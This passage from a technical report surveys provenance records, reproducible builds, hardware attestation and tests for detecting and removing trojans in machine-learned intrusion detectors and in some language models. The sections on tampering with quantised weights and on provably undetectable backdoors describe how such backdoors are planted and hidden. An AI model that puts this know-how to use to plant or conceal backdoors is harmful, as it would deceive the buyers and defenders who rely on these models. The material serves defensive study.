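A valid signature shows who released a detector, but not how they made it. To check that, a buyer needs the detector's lineage, a chain of signed statements that links the deployed file to the data, labels, code and tools used to make it.

### What each statement records

Each statement, also called an attestation, gives the hashes of what went into a step and of what came out. Whoever carried out the step signs it. For a detector, the chain could look like this:

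| Step | What the statement links | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Packet files to a network, a date and a version of the feature extractor | Whoever recorded the traffic |
| Labelling | Flows to labels, and to the rules or people that assigned them | The labelling firm |
| Code | A library release to its source code | The service that built the release |
| Training | Data, labels, code and settings to weights and scaling values | The trainer, or the service that ran the job |
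| Conversion | Weights, tool and settings to a file for one type of chip | The converter |
| Deployment | The converted file to a particular sensor | The sensor, if it can sign reports about itself |

The buyer checks the signatures and then compares the hashes from one record to the next. The labels that the labelling firm signed should have the same hash as the labels in the training statement. If the hashes differ, someone changed the labels between signing and training, or the trainer used a different copy.

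A vendor that signs its own training statement can still lie by naming a clean dataset and training on another, and inspecting the weights alone won't reveal this. A statement from a party with less to gain, such as the cloud service that ran the job, is more trustworthy.

Even an accurate record doesn't make poisoned data safe. Suppose a compromised camera sends flows containing a trigger while a vendor is recording traffic for training. The vendor hashes the recording, trains on it and signs a true statement about every step. All the checks pass even though the detector has a trojan. In guidance on AI supply chains published with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication.

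Once someone finds poisoned data in a recording, the vendor can use the record to look up every model it trained on that recording, including later versions that started from an affected model's weights.

### Tracing a model back to its sources

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system that stores lineage as a graph, adapted from one for authenticating photos and videos. Every dataset, piece of software and model has a signed manifest with its hashes, and the manifest can point to the manifests of whatever it came from. For example, a fine-tuned detector's manifest points to the pretrained model's manifest, which points to the manifest for that model's training data. A converted dataset's manifest points to the manifest of the original dataset.

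For large datasets, the manifest can hold a separate hash for each batch of examples, so the training program can recheck the data as it reads it. However, each batch size needs its own set of hashes. The system also writes manifests to a public ledger that preserves their order, which makes it hard for a signer to backdate one.

The paper's title overstates what the system can do. If all the computers involved are secure, as Stokes and colleagues assume, nobody can alter a signed dataset unnoticed. But the publisher may have poisoned the dataset before signing it. An attack might also happen on the training computer, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed with their altered loss code. The paper describes a working web service but no test against an actual attack.

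*Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where one of a model's datasets is discredited after the model is already in use. Its system stores a signed list of the model's components with the model, and a web tool checks whether any of them has since become invalid. An operator could use a similar system to find out quickly whether a poisoned dataset affects its detectors, but only after someone has discovered and reported the poisoning.

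### Records from the build service

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for build records. According to Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, such a record contains the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and hashes of the dependencies. The format comes from in-toto, an open framework in which each statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches a signed claim about it. A training run fits this format reasonably well if the data and libraries are treated as dependencies and the weights as the output.

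SLSA's *Build* track has three levels, which differ mainly in how hard the record is to forge. At level 1 the record may be unsigned, so forging it is trivial. At level 2 a hosted service writes and signs it, which protects against changes after the build. At level 3 the service also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. At this level a malicious training library could still plant a trojan in the weights, but it would be very hard for it to forge the record of which library ran.

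The SolarWinds attack shows why the build itself needs protection. Intruders got into SolarWinds' build system and added malicious code to updates for its Orion software. According to Enyedi, roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded these updates, which carried trusted signatures. SLSA's higher levels are meant to make such an attack harder.

SLSA doesn't address vendors that intentionally produce malicious software, and it offers no solution to this problem for closed-source products. A product's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies. A vendor could train a detector on a level 3 service using a dataset of unknown origin, so a buyer should ask about each dataset and library separately.

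### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together national cybersecurity agencies, published minimum contents for AI systems in May. For a detector, the main entries would be:

- the model's producer, version and hash, and any earlier model that it came from
- each dataset's hash and origin, including how people collected and labelled it
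- the expected inputs and how the system prepares them
- the software libraries, and a link to a separate list of hardware, if one exists.

The list's author signs it but may not be the producer. An outsider can compile the list from the finished product and should write "unknown" for any hash they can't calculate. The buyer therefore needs to know who wrote the list and at what stage. The minimum contents don't include a separate entry for conversion settings, and a link to documentation is enough to describe the training.

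The contents of a bill of materials are voluntary, and the agencies consider one insufficient unless it feeds into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. Scanners work well for libraries because they can compare library versions with public databases of known flaws. There seems to be no such database for poisoned datasets or trojaned weights, so for those a bill of materials mainly helps after someone has discovered the problem.

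### How conversion breaks the link

Makers usually sign the weights as they trained them, while many users run a converted copy that stores each weight in fewer bits. Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could verify that such a copy came from the stated original. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers. Of these, 198 contained a usable file, and for each they checked whether the publisher had recorded enough for someone else to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same bits.

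None of the 198 passed. By comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Failure was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the compiler and its settings, but the publishers' descriptions were incomplete too. Only 19 named the version of the conversion program, and none fully described the build environment.

The result measures how well the files were documented, and many of them can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the better-documented repositories. Using only the information on the model's page, they rebuilt one. With two more details, they rebuilt seven on an x86 processor, the usual type in PCs and servers, and five on an ARM processor. Those details were the number format used for each part of the model, which is in the converted file's header, and a compiler setting,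 which a verifier would have to guess.

The compiler setting decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it calculates a × b + c. For example, the product in 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 5.6088. A processor that keeps three significant digits gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, and 0.00880 if it rounds only at the end. A difference like this can change the step size that the converter picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored values. When Liu and Tsai set the compiler to round twice, the two types of processor produced identical files in all four formats tested. The model's prediction error rose by a negligible 0.06%.

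Calibration, in which some converters run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, was harder to repeat. Liu and Tsai used the same text as the publisher, but none of the 186 sets of measurements matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A converter therefore has to publish the measurements, not just the sample text.

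Accepting small differences would leave room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could move about two million of them by one step each, and this would be hard to distinguish from the variation between untampered conversions. Targeted changes are worse, because even a small one can alter the model's output without being detected. Liu and Tsai slightly edited the weights for a single word and changed the model's next word in two out of three tests, and none of their statistical checks detected the edit.

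They therefore propose exact repetition:

1. The converter signs a manifest with the hashes of the original weights and calibration measurements, the format of each part, the program version and the compiler settings.
2. The conversion program uses settings that give the same result on every supported machine.
3. Independent parties repeat the conversion and report in a public log whether their file matches.
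4. Users look up the result and don't have to repeat anything themselves.

One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a mismatch, so rebuilding would catch the altered rounding tool that Chen, Zhang and colleagues built. It wouldn't catch weights that a malicious trainer has prepared so that normal rounding activates a trojan, because every honest rebuilder would get the same trojaned file.

### What carries over to detectors on small devices

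The figure of zero out of 198 covers only popular language models in one format, but the underlying problem also affects a detector whose vendor signs the original weights and then converts them for a small chip. The manifest would need to list the number of bits in each layer, the rounding rule, the tool version, the target chip and the hash of any calibration traffic. The vendor may not want to release that traffic, particularly if it came from customers. It could instead publish the value ranges the tool calculated from the traffic, which are enough to repeat the rounding.

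Small detectors are easier to check in some ways. If the converted detector uses only whole numbers, its additions give the same total in any order, so its output should be identical on any correctly working processor. With only 10,500 weights, the buyer can also compare every one instead of sampling. Liu and Tsai considered checking a random sample of blocks in a language model with 7 billion weights. If an attacker had altered 100 of its 27 million blocks, a verifier would need to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

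An FPGA adds another step, because design software has to arrange the circuit and write the bitstream. The arrangement can depend on the software version and a random starting value, so the vendor would have to record both. If the buyer still can't reproduce the bitstream, they can repeat the earlier steps, up to the rounded weights or lookup tables. Repeating those steps wouldn't reveal a trojan that the design software adds afterwards, like the counter in FINN.

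### Repeating the training run

Repeating the conversion can't reveal that someone edited the weights beforehand. To detect that, the buyer has to retrain the detector with the same data, code and settings, and check whether the weights match.

Repeating the training takes little computation for a small detector. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so one pass of a 10,500-weight network over 2.3 million flows takes about 145 billion operations. At ten billion operations per second, 100 passes would take about 24 minutes. The network that Bachl and colleagues used has about 100 times as many weights and would take nearly two days at that speed, though a graphics processor would be much faster. For a large language model, repeating the training costs as much as the original run, which few buyers could afford.

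The main obstacle is that training often gives slightly different results each time. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step builds on the previous weights, so small differences can grow.

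A vendor can avoid much of this by fixing the random starting values and the order of the examples, and by training on one processor core with fixed library versions. That is slow for large models but practical for small detectors. The buyer may still need the same type of processor as the vendor. When Liu and Tsai repeated a conversion with the same program on the same machine, they always got the same result, but calibration differed between processor types.

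If the weights don't match exactly, the buyer has to decide how much difference to accept, and a trojan might fit within that margin. A simpler option is to install the newly trained copy and discard the vendor's. This removes any trojan planted by editing the finished weights, but not one that comes from the data or the training code, because the second run would plant it again.

### Proofs of training

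Verification takes less computation if the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier can then repeat the training for only some of the intervals. The saved weights take up little storage for a small detector, since 1,000 copies of 10,500 weights come to 42 megabytes. For GPT2-XL, the language model in the Sentry tests, 1,000 copies would take up more than 6 terabytes.

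Random checks can easily miss a single bad step. If the trainer replaced the weights in one of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of picking that one. The verifier can start with the intervals in which the weights changed most, but an attacker could spread the change over many small steps. The verifier also needs access to the training data and has to allow for rounding differences, as in a full repeat.

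Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. The such systems that Liu and Tsai discuss check how a finished model is used, not how it was made. For a small detector, repeating the training in full is probably simpler than either kind of proof, if the vendor will share the data.

### Evidence from hardware

A vendor that won't share its data can train inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to stop even the computer's owner from tampering with it. The processor signs a statement that uses hashes to identify which program ran on which inputs, with a key certified by the chip's maker. The buyer can then check the hashes without repeating the training, so rounding differences between training runs don't matter.

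To train a detector in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the vendor needs suitable hardware and has to adapt its training program, and the protection may slow training down. A detector that trains on a CPU alone at least avoids the extra work of protecting a graphics processor. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker and can inspect only a hash of the data, not the data itself. Liu and Tsai point out that a TEE can prove that an approved conversion program ran on the stated inputs, but not that the program is correct. The same is true of a training program.

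Remote attestation applies a similar idea to the deployed sensor. At start-up, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. A security chip combines these hashes into one value:

rᵢ = h(rᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the hash of the i-th piece and h is a hash function. To check the sensor, the operator sends it a random number. The security chip signs that number together with the final value, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. The operator compares the value with the one expected for the approved software.

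The attestation report covers the model file only if the software that loads the file also hashes it. A threshold stored in a database could again be left out, and the report doesn't cover changes made after the check, such as a bit that an attacker flips in memory. Attestation only reports a problem, while a related feature, verified boot, blocks software without a valid signature from starting.

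Neither feature would reveal a trojan in the detector's chip. The altered accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues built replaces weights after they leave memory, so the dataset, training record, converted file and copy in memory would all still have the right hashes, and the sensor would correctly report that it had loaded the approved model. On an FPGA, the sensor could also hash the bitstream. That would catch a bitstream replaced after the vendor approved it, but not one that already contained the trojan at approval.

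### What government agencies recommend

The most detailed official advice on training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that the original supplier sign the data and that anyone who changes it sign the new version. It also recommends keeping every version in an append-only database and having the training program stop if the database fails its certificate check. For a detector, these measures would make it harder to tamper with the replay buffer between updates.

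The agencies also suggest that buyers require dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This has limited value because a supplier can honestly certify poisoned data that nobody has discovered. The agencies acknowledge that filtering out malicious data is still a best-effort task. They also suggest that sudden changes in performance point to an attack, and gradual ones to changing data. That may help detect cruder poisoning, but a trojan may cause no visible change until the attacker uses the trigger.

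The Australian Signals Directorate updated its guidance in March 2026. Among other things, it advises organisations to:

- require a bill of materials for AI systems
- keep a register of tested and approved model versions
- use signed drivers and firmware, and verified boot.

The agency also recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies the components and instructions so that users can build the model and check the result. It says tools that track every change to a dataset are still in development. It states that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, but names no victims.

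In July 2026, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* updated the baseline for software in general, with support from agencies in many countries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) confirms that this baseline also covers AI software.

None of this guidance is specific to learned intrusion detectors, so a buyer would have to add the details that matter for them, such as the feature extractor, scaling values and conversion settings. The Australian agency advises putting security requirements and audit rights into contracts, which is probably the only way to get such records from a reluctant vendor.

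### Insertion points and checks

The table assumes that an independent service writes the records, that training can be repeated exactly, and that the buyer rejects anything that fails a check. "Attested hardware" means a TEE for training and conversion, and remote attestation for the sensor. "Traceable" means the records help find affected detectors after someone discovers the trojan another way.

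| Where the trojan enters | Signature on the released files | Signed records of each step | Repeating the step | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, before the supplier signs it | Missed | Traceable | Missed | Traceable |
| Data, after the supplier signs it | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Labels, falsified by the labelling firm | Missed | Traceable | Missed, unless someone labels a sample again | Traceable |
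| Training code, in an official library release | Missed | Traceable | Missed, if the repeat uses the same release | Traceable |
| Weights, edited between training and release | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Model file, altered after release | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Conversion, with an altered tool | Missed | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Conversion, with weights prepared to change when rounded | Missed | Traceable | Missed | Traceable |
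| Chip | Missed | Traceable, if the records list chip batches | Missed | Missed |
| Update, signed by a malicious vendor | Missed | Traceable | Depends on which step the vendor altered | Traceable |

If the vendor is the attacker and writes its own records, the second column is too optimistic. The vendor can edit the weights and sign a false statement that they came straight from training, or name a different conversion tool from the one it used. Repeating the steps would expose both lies, but only if the vendor provides the data, code and settings. A buyer who can't get these would have to rely on tests of the finished detector or, if the vendor used it from the start, on attested hardware.

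## Testing a suspect detector and removing a trojan

A buyer who can't get the vendor's records has to test the finished detector. Some buyers see only its outputs, some also have the weights, and a few have the training data as well. The tests below examine the model, so they can't find a trojan in the chip. Finding one requires the hardware checks described earlier.

### Why accuracy on ordinary traffic reveals little

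Take a trojaned detector that agrees with a clean one on every flow without the trigger. Only flows with the trigger can then make their accuracies differ. If a fraction q of the test flows carries the trigger,

|A_trojan − A_clean| ≤ q.

If the trojan also changes the verdict on a share d of the other flows, the limit is q + d.

If 10 of 100,000 test flows happen to carry the trigger, the trojan can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Chance has a larger effect. The measured accuracy of a 99% accurate detector typically varies by √(0.99 × 0.01 / 100,000), or about 0.03 points, between random test sets of this size.

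Usually q is zero. Only 7 of the more than two million flows in UNSW-NB15 have a varying time-to-live (TTL), so a random test set of 100,000 flows has less than a 30% chance of containing at least one. If that flow is harmless, "benign" is also the right answer, so the test still does not reveal a trojan.

### Tests that need only the outputs

The buyer therefore has to create unusual flows on purpose. A partial dependence plot does this for one feature at a time. It sets feature i to the same value w in every flow, averages the detector's scores, and repeats this for many values of w:

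PDPᵢ(w) = E[ f(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, w, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xₙ) ].

In practice, the average over a set of recorded flows replaces the expectation E. Suppose half the flows are attacks scoring 0.993 and half are benign flows scoring 0.007, so the average is 0.5. If some value of w lowers every flow's sum s by 10, the attack scores drop to 0.007, the benign scores to almost 0, and the average to about 0.003. The plot then dips deeply at that value.

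Bachl and colleagues found such a dip in the neural network they had trojaned with CIC-IDS-2017 data. The score dropped sharply at certain low values of the TTL's standard deviation, a feature that should hardly affect the verdict. They also plotted the range from 0 to 5 separately. A separate plot like this is useful for any feature with a wide range, because widely spaced test values could skip a narrow dip. Averaging over attack flows only also helps, because nearly all scores in a realistic mix of traffic are already close to zero and a dip would be hard to see.

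A dip doesn't prove that anyone planted a trojan. The plots for average TTL also showed a strong effect, but this came from the accidental TTL differences in the datasets described earlier.

Setting one feature without changing the others can produce impossible flows, for which the detector's scores mean little. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots reduce this problem by using only flows whose real value is close to w. Bachl and colleagues used the ten closest. This may be a disadvantage for a rare trigger, since a buyer's clean data might not contain ten flows close to it.

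These tests take little computing for a small detector. Trying 100 values of each of 121 features on 1,000 attack flows requires 12.1 million verdicts. A detector with 10,500 weights, running at ten billion multiplications per second, produces them in about 13 seconds. Trying all pairs of features takes about 21 hours, and all triples nearly ten years. A trigger that needs an unusual combination of three ordinary values, like those Pleiter and colleagues built, could therefore escape this kind of search. So could the triggers in *TrojanFlow*, which differ from flow to flow.

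The owner of a sealed appliance can't set features directly, but can replay recorded attacks with one property of the packets changed, such as the TTL or the time between packets, and see whether the alerts stop. This is slower than setting features directly, but an attacker could send every flow tested.

### Tests that need the weights

With the weights, the buyer can calculate which small change to the inputs would lower the score fastest and doesn't have to try every combination. Trigger inversion searches for one change δ that makes many attacks look benign, by minimising

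Σ ℓ( f(x + δ), benign ) + λ · ‖δ‖₁

over a set of attack flows x. The second term keeps the change small and limits it to a few features.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, though it needed a lot of computing. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on smaller models when the tester had other models for comparison.

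Those conditions suit intrusion detectors fairly well. In most rounds of the programme, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), participants received a set of networks that performed the same task and were labelled clean or poisoned. A buyer with suitable traffic could train such a set. Training 200 reference models would take a little over three days on one processor core, at the 24 minutes per run estimated earlier for a small detector. But the set would contain only the kinds of trojan the buyer thought to plant. Reese and colleagues also found that methods developed for one type of data often failed on another and took significant work to adapt.

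Trigger inversion is also harder to use on a detector that has only two labels, benign and malicious. In an image classifier with many labels, a trojan stands out if one label is much easier to reach than the others, but two labels don't allow that comparison. Severi and colleagues therefore consider two well-known trigger inversion tools, Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation, hard to adapt to security data. A buyer can still run the search, but has to judge whether the change it finds is a trigger or a real difference between attacks and normal traffic.

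### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning removes parts of a model that are inactive on ordinary data, in the hope that the trojan is among them. It needs clean validation data but no knowledge of the trigger. Bachl and colleagues passed clean flows through their trojaned network and switched off the least active nodes first. They tried this in all layers, in the first layer only and in the last layer only, but never removed the trojan, and accuracy on normal traffic fell when they pruned too many nodes.

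They then tried to find out why pruning had failed. Counting how often a node was active, instead of how strongly, made no difference. Tests of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off nodes, didn't explain the failure either. In case the shortage of attack flows mattered, they reversed the trojan so that it made benign flows look malicious, but pruning still failed. Finally, they measured how closely each node's activity followed the presence of the trigger. Most nodes handled both the trigger and ordinary traffic, so there was no separate group to remove.

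Fine-tuning continues training on clean data to gradually remove the trojan. It weakened the trojan only a little, and only after more passes over the data than training a new network took. The earlier slope calculation suggests why. Flows without the trigger contribute nothing to it, so clean data provides no signal for changing the weight on the trigger. Combining pruning with fine-tuning had a noticeable effect only when Bachl and colleagues pruned the first layer, and they doubt that this would work for more complex triggers.

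A harsher method, Selective Amnesia, trains the network on random labels until it forgets everything, then retrains it on the original task with clean data. Severi and colleagues tested it against a clean-label trojan in a network trained to detect the Neris botnet. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and even 10% did not remove the trojan completely.

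Pruning worked much better on random forests. A decision tree sends each flow through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the verdict. Suppose one question is whether the TTL varies, and "yes" leads to a leaf marked "benign". If no clean flow reaches that leaf, removing it blocks the attack without changing the verdict on any clean flow. A leaf affects only the flows that reach it, whereas a node in a neural network usually affects many kinds of traffic.

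Bachl and colleagues removed the least used leaves first. Their best version removed only "benign" leaves and broke ties by starting with the shallowest. On UNSW-NB15, the trojan's success rate approached zero, while accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves gone. Pruning needed only 1% of the original validation data. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of triggered attacks still got through, probably because some ordinary flows in that dataset also have a varying TTL and keep the relevant leaves in use.

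The forests were about as accurate as the neural networks on both datasets, so ease of repair is a reason to choose a forest. The buyer should collect the validation data independently, because a malicious vendor could include a few triggered flows in its own validation set, which would prevent the trojan's leaves from being pruned.

### Activation clustering

If the buyer also has the training data, it can use activation clustering to look for examples that the detector classifies as benign in an unusual way. The method records the outputs of the last hidden layer for every flow that the detector labels benign, then sorts the flows into two groups by those outputs. Truly benign flows should fall into one group and attacks with the trigger into the other.

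Chathoth and Lee tried this on the trojan they had planted with extra packets, and the triggered attacks were spread over both groups. They also calculated silhouette scores. If a flow's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

so values near 1 mean well-separated groups. The average was 0.62 for two groups, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four.

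Chathoth and Lee take the peak at three as a sign that the trojan is well hidden. This is weak evidence, because benign traffic from several kinds of device could form three groups without any trojan. The mixing of triggered attacks with benign flows is stronger evidence. A buyer would probably find the trojan even harder to detect, because the test included attacks carrying the trigger, while the poisoned training data contained the trigger only in benign traffic.

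### Tracing the trigger through active paths

Høyheim and colleagues look at how much each feature contributes to the verdict, not just at the last layer. Their method relies on a property of networks whose nodes output either zero or their input sum. For any single flow, some nodes are on and the rest are off. The nodes that are off can be ignored, and what remains is a plain weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature j to the verdict on flow i is then

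φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the feature's value and βᵢⱼ is its weight in that sum.

Take a tiny network with two features, the packet rate r and the TTL value t, and two hidden nodes:

A = max(0, 2r), B = max(0, t − r), s = 3A − 4B.

An ordinary attack has r = 1 and t = 0. Node B is off, so s = 6r = 6, and the TTL contributes nothing. With the trigger, t = 4 and B switches on, so s = 6r − 4(t − r) = 10r − 4t = −6. The packet rate contributes 10 and the TTL −16, so the TTL alone changes the verdict from malicious to benign. The route from t through B to the output is an active path, a chain of weights that connects a feature to the output through nodes that are on.

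Høyheim and colleagues use these contributions in four steps:

1. Calculate the contributions for all flows that the detector labels benign.
2. Compress them to a few dimensions and group similar flows with a clustering program that chooses the number of groups itself.
3. Compare each group's average contributions with those of the largest group, which should represent normal behaviour, and list the features that differ most.
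4. Have an analyst check the values of those features for anything suspicious, such as one value that keeps recurring.

They tested the method on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company's network, after planting a trigger that set a flow's highest TTL to 66. The clustering produced two groups, and the highest TTL was the feature that differed most between them. All 3,233 flows in the smaller group had the value 66, compared with 3 of about 38,600 in the larger one.

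To remove the trojan, they looked for paths that the suspicious group used more than 50 times and set the associated weights between the TTL feature and the first hidden layer to zero. This needs no retraining or new labels. They repeated the experiment with a second trigger that also set the lowest TTL to 61:

| Flows labelled correctly | One feature, before | One feature, after | Two features, before | Two features, after |
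|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Malicious, without trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Benign, with trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% | 99.99% | 99.96% |
| Benign, without trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% | 99.57% | 99.71% |

After the repair, the detector caught about as many attacks with the trigger as without it. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 10,000 flows, 231 of them malicious. If so, the first repair raised the number of triggered attacks caught from 12 to 210, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the final rate. That improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but the small differences between the other figures may be.

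The experiment used one simulated dataset, and the researchers planted both trojans themselves, so they could confirm the repair with the exact trigger. The method also needs data in which the trigger occurs often enough to form a group, and here it occurred in 1% of the flows. A rate of 0.005% was enough for Spelter and colleagues, but at that rate this dataset would contain only about 95 triggered flows, and few paths might reach the threshold of 50 uses. The features also stood out less with the two-feature trigger, so more complex triggers could be harder to find.

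An analyst has to decide whether a group is suspicious, because the method can't tell a trojan from a harmless quirk that the detector learned by accident. Høyheim and colleagues did not compare the method with simpler remedies. For example, once the analyst suspects the highest TTL, replacing that feature with a constant before it reaches the network would also disable the one-feature trigger. This might reduce accuracy slightly, but it requires no knowledge of the paths.

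### Filtering the data and training again

The 2024 filter by Severi and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a check on training data, produces a new detector instead of repairing the old one. It assumes that only a small share of the benign examples is poisoned, and works in five steps:

1. A decision tree ranks the features, and the filter keeps the most influential ones. For network traffic, it kept 4 of about 1,100.
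2. A clustering program groups the benign examples by these features.
3. The filter trains a model on the largest group, which is probably clean, plus all the malicious examples.
4. It measures the model's error on each remaining group, adds the 5% of groups with the lowest error to the training data, and trains again.
5. It stops when it has added 80% of the groups, and either discards the rest or "patches" them by replacing their influential features with values from the accepted data.

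Poisoned groups should come last because their triggers resemble malicious traffic, so a model that hasn't learned the trigger expects the label "malicious". The table shows the results for gradient boosting on the Neris botnet data, averaged over two ways of choosing the trigger:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Success after discarding | Success after patching | F1 after discarding | F1 after patching |
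|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 85.93% | 90.61% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% | 94.84% | 93.19% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% | 95.43% | 93.37% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 87.13% | 92.64% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% | 96.50% | 95.27% |

Discarding stopped the attack almost completely but sometimes also removed useful data. It wrongly flagged between 0.02% and 0.21% of benign inputs, which would mean 200 to 2,100 false alerts per million benign inputs. Patching kept this rate below 0.1% and gave steadier F1 scores, though they were higher in only two of the five rows. Patching did badly on a second task, detecting malicious programs. At a 2% poisoning rate on that task, the attack succeeded 68% of the time after patching, 59% without any defence and 21% after discarding. Discarding therefore seems safer if the buyer can accept losing some data.

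More of the poison got past the filter when the attacker used generated connections that imitate benign traffic. Severi and colleagues also expect that an attacker who knows about the filter could build the trigger partly from unimportant features, so that the poisoned examples no longer form a group. Such a trigger would probably work less often. They didn't test relabelled attacks, which might also produce high errors because everything about them except the trigger looks malicious.

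Some defences offer mathematical guarantees. One divides the training data into many parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that each poisoned example can influence only one vote. Severi and colleagues cite a result for small images in which using 250 parts guaranteed that the verdict would not change for half of the test set, provided the attacker added or removed no more than nine examples. An attacker who poisons 0.005% of CIC-IDS-2017 adds about 115 examples.

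### Trojans that no test can find

Some trojans are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two kinds of tester.

Some testers can only query the model. An attacker can hide a trojan from them by adding a circuit that reads part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's verdict. Without the private key, nobody can find even one input on which the trojaned model differs from the original. This is provable for any model, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

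The second tester sees all the weights and the training data. This proof covers a particular kind of network with one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights gᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but hides a secret key k. Adding k to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by roughly one half plus a whole number. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which flips the verdict. Telling these weights from untampered random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with ordinary nodes, under a different assumption.

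In the second construction, the attacker tampers only with the random starting values used in training. A buyer who repeats the training with the vendor's values would reproduce the trojan exactly, and a proof that the vendor ran the right program on the right data wouldn't expose it. The buyer should therefore use the vendor's values only to check the vendor's claims, and train the copy it deploys with new random ones.

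It is unclear how far these proofs apply to real intrusion detectors. Most networks train all their layers, and it is not known whether the second trojan would survive that. The first trojan needs room in the input for a signature, which is commonly about 64 bytes long. An attacker would struggle to encode that many exact bits in flow features, some of which change in transit, but would have more room if the detector read whole packets. Someone who inspects the weights of a small network might also see the signature circuit. The proofs rule out a test that finds every trojan in every model, but looking for trojans in a typical flow detector may still be useful.

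Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it at all. A buyer who fine-tunes a detector should therefore check that the weights have changed.

By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trojan planted only through the labels of training examples can't be hard to reconstruct in this sense. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the detector to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train a model to recognise it too. In tests on four language models, the attacker's model recognised a learnable secret pattern with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's with 85–93%. When the pattern was too hard to learn, neither model did better than chance.

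However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a buyer usually has none before the first attack. Storing packets for some time helps, because if someone discovers an attack by other means, the stored traffic may contain examples. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label attacks in which the trigger appears in benign traffic during training and in malicious traffic later.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

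A trojan may be removable even if nobody can detect it, just as washing hands removes germs that nobody can see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison for methods that never query a suspect model directly on the input in question. Suppose the correct outputs follow a straight line, f(x) = 2x + 1, and the attacker has changed the model's output at x = 5. The defender queries the model at 1 and 3 instead, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line to get 11 at x = 5. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against a few wrong outputs.

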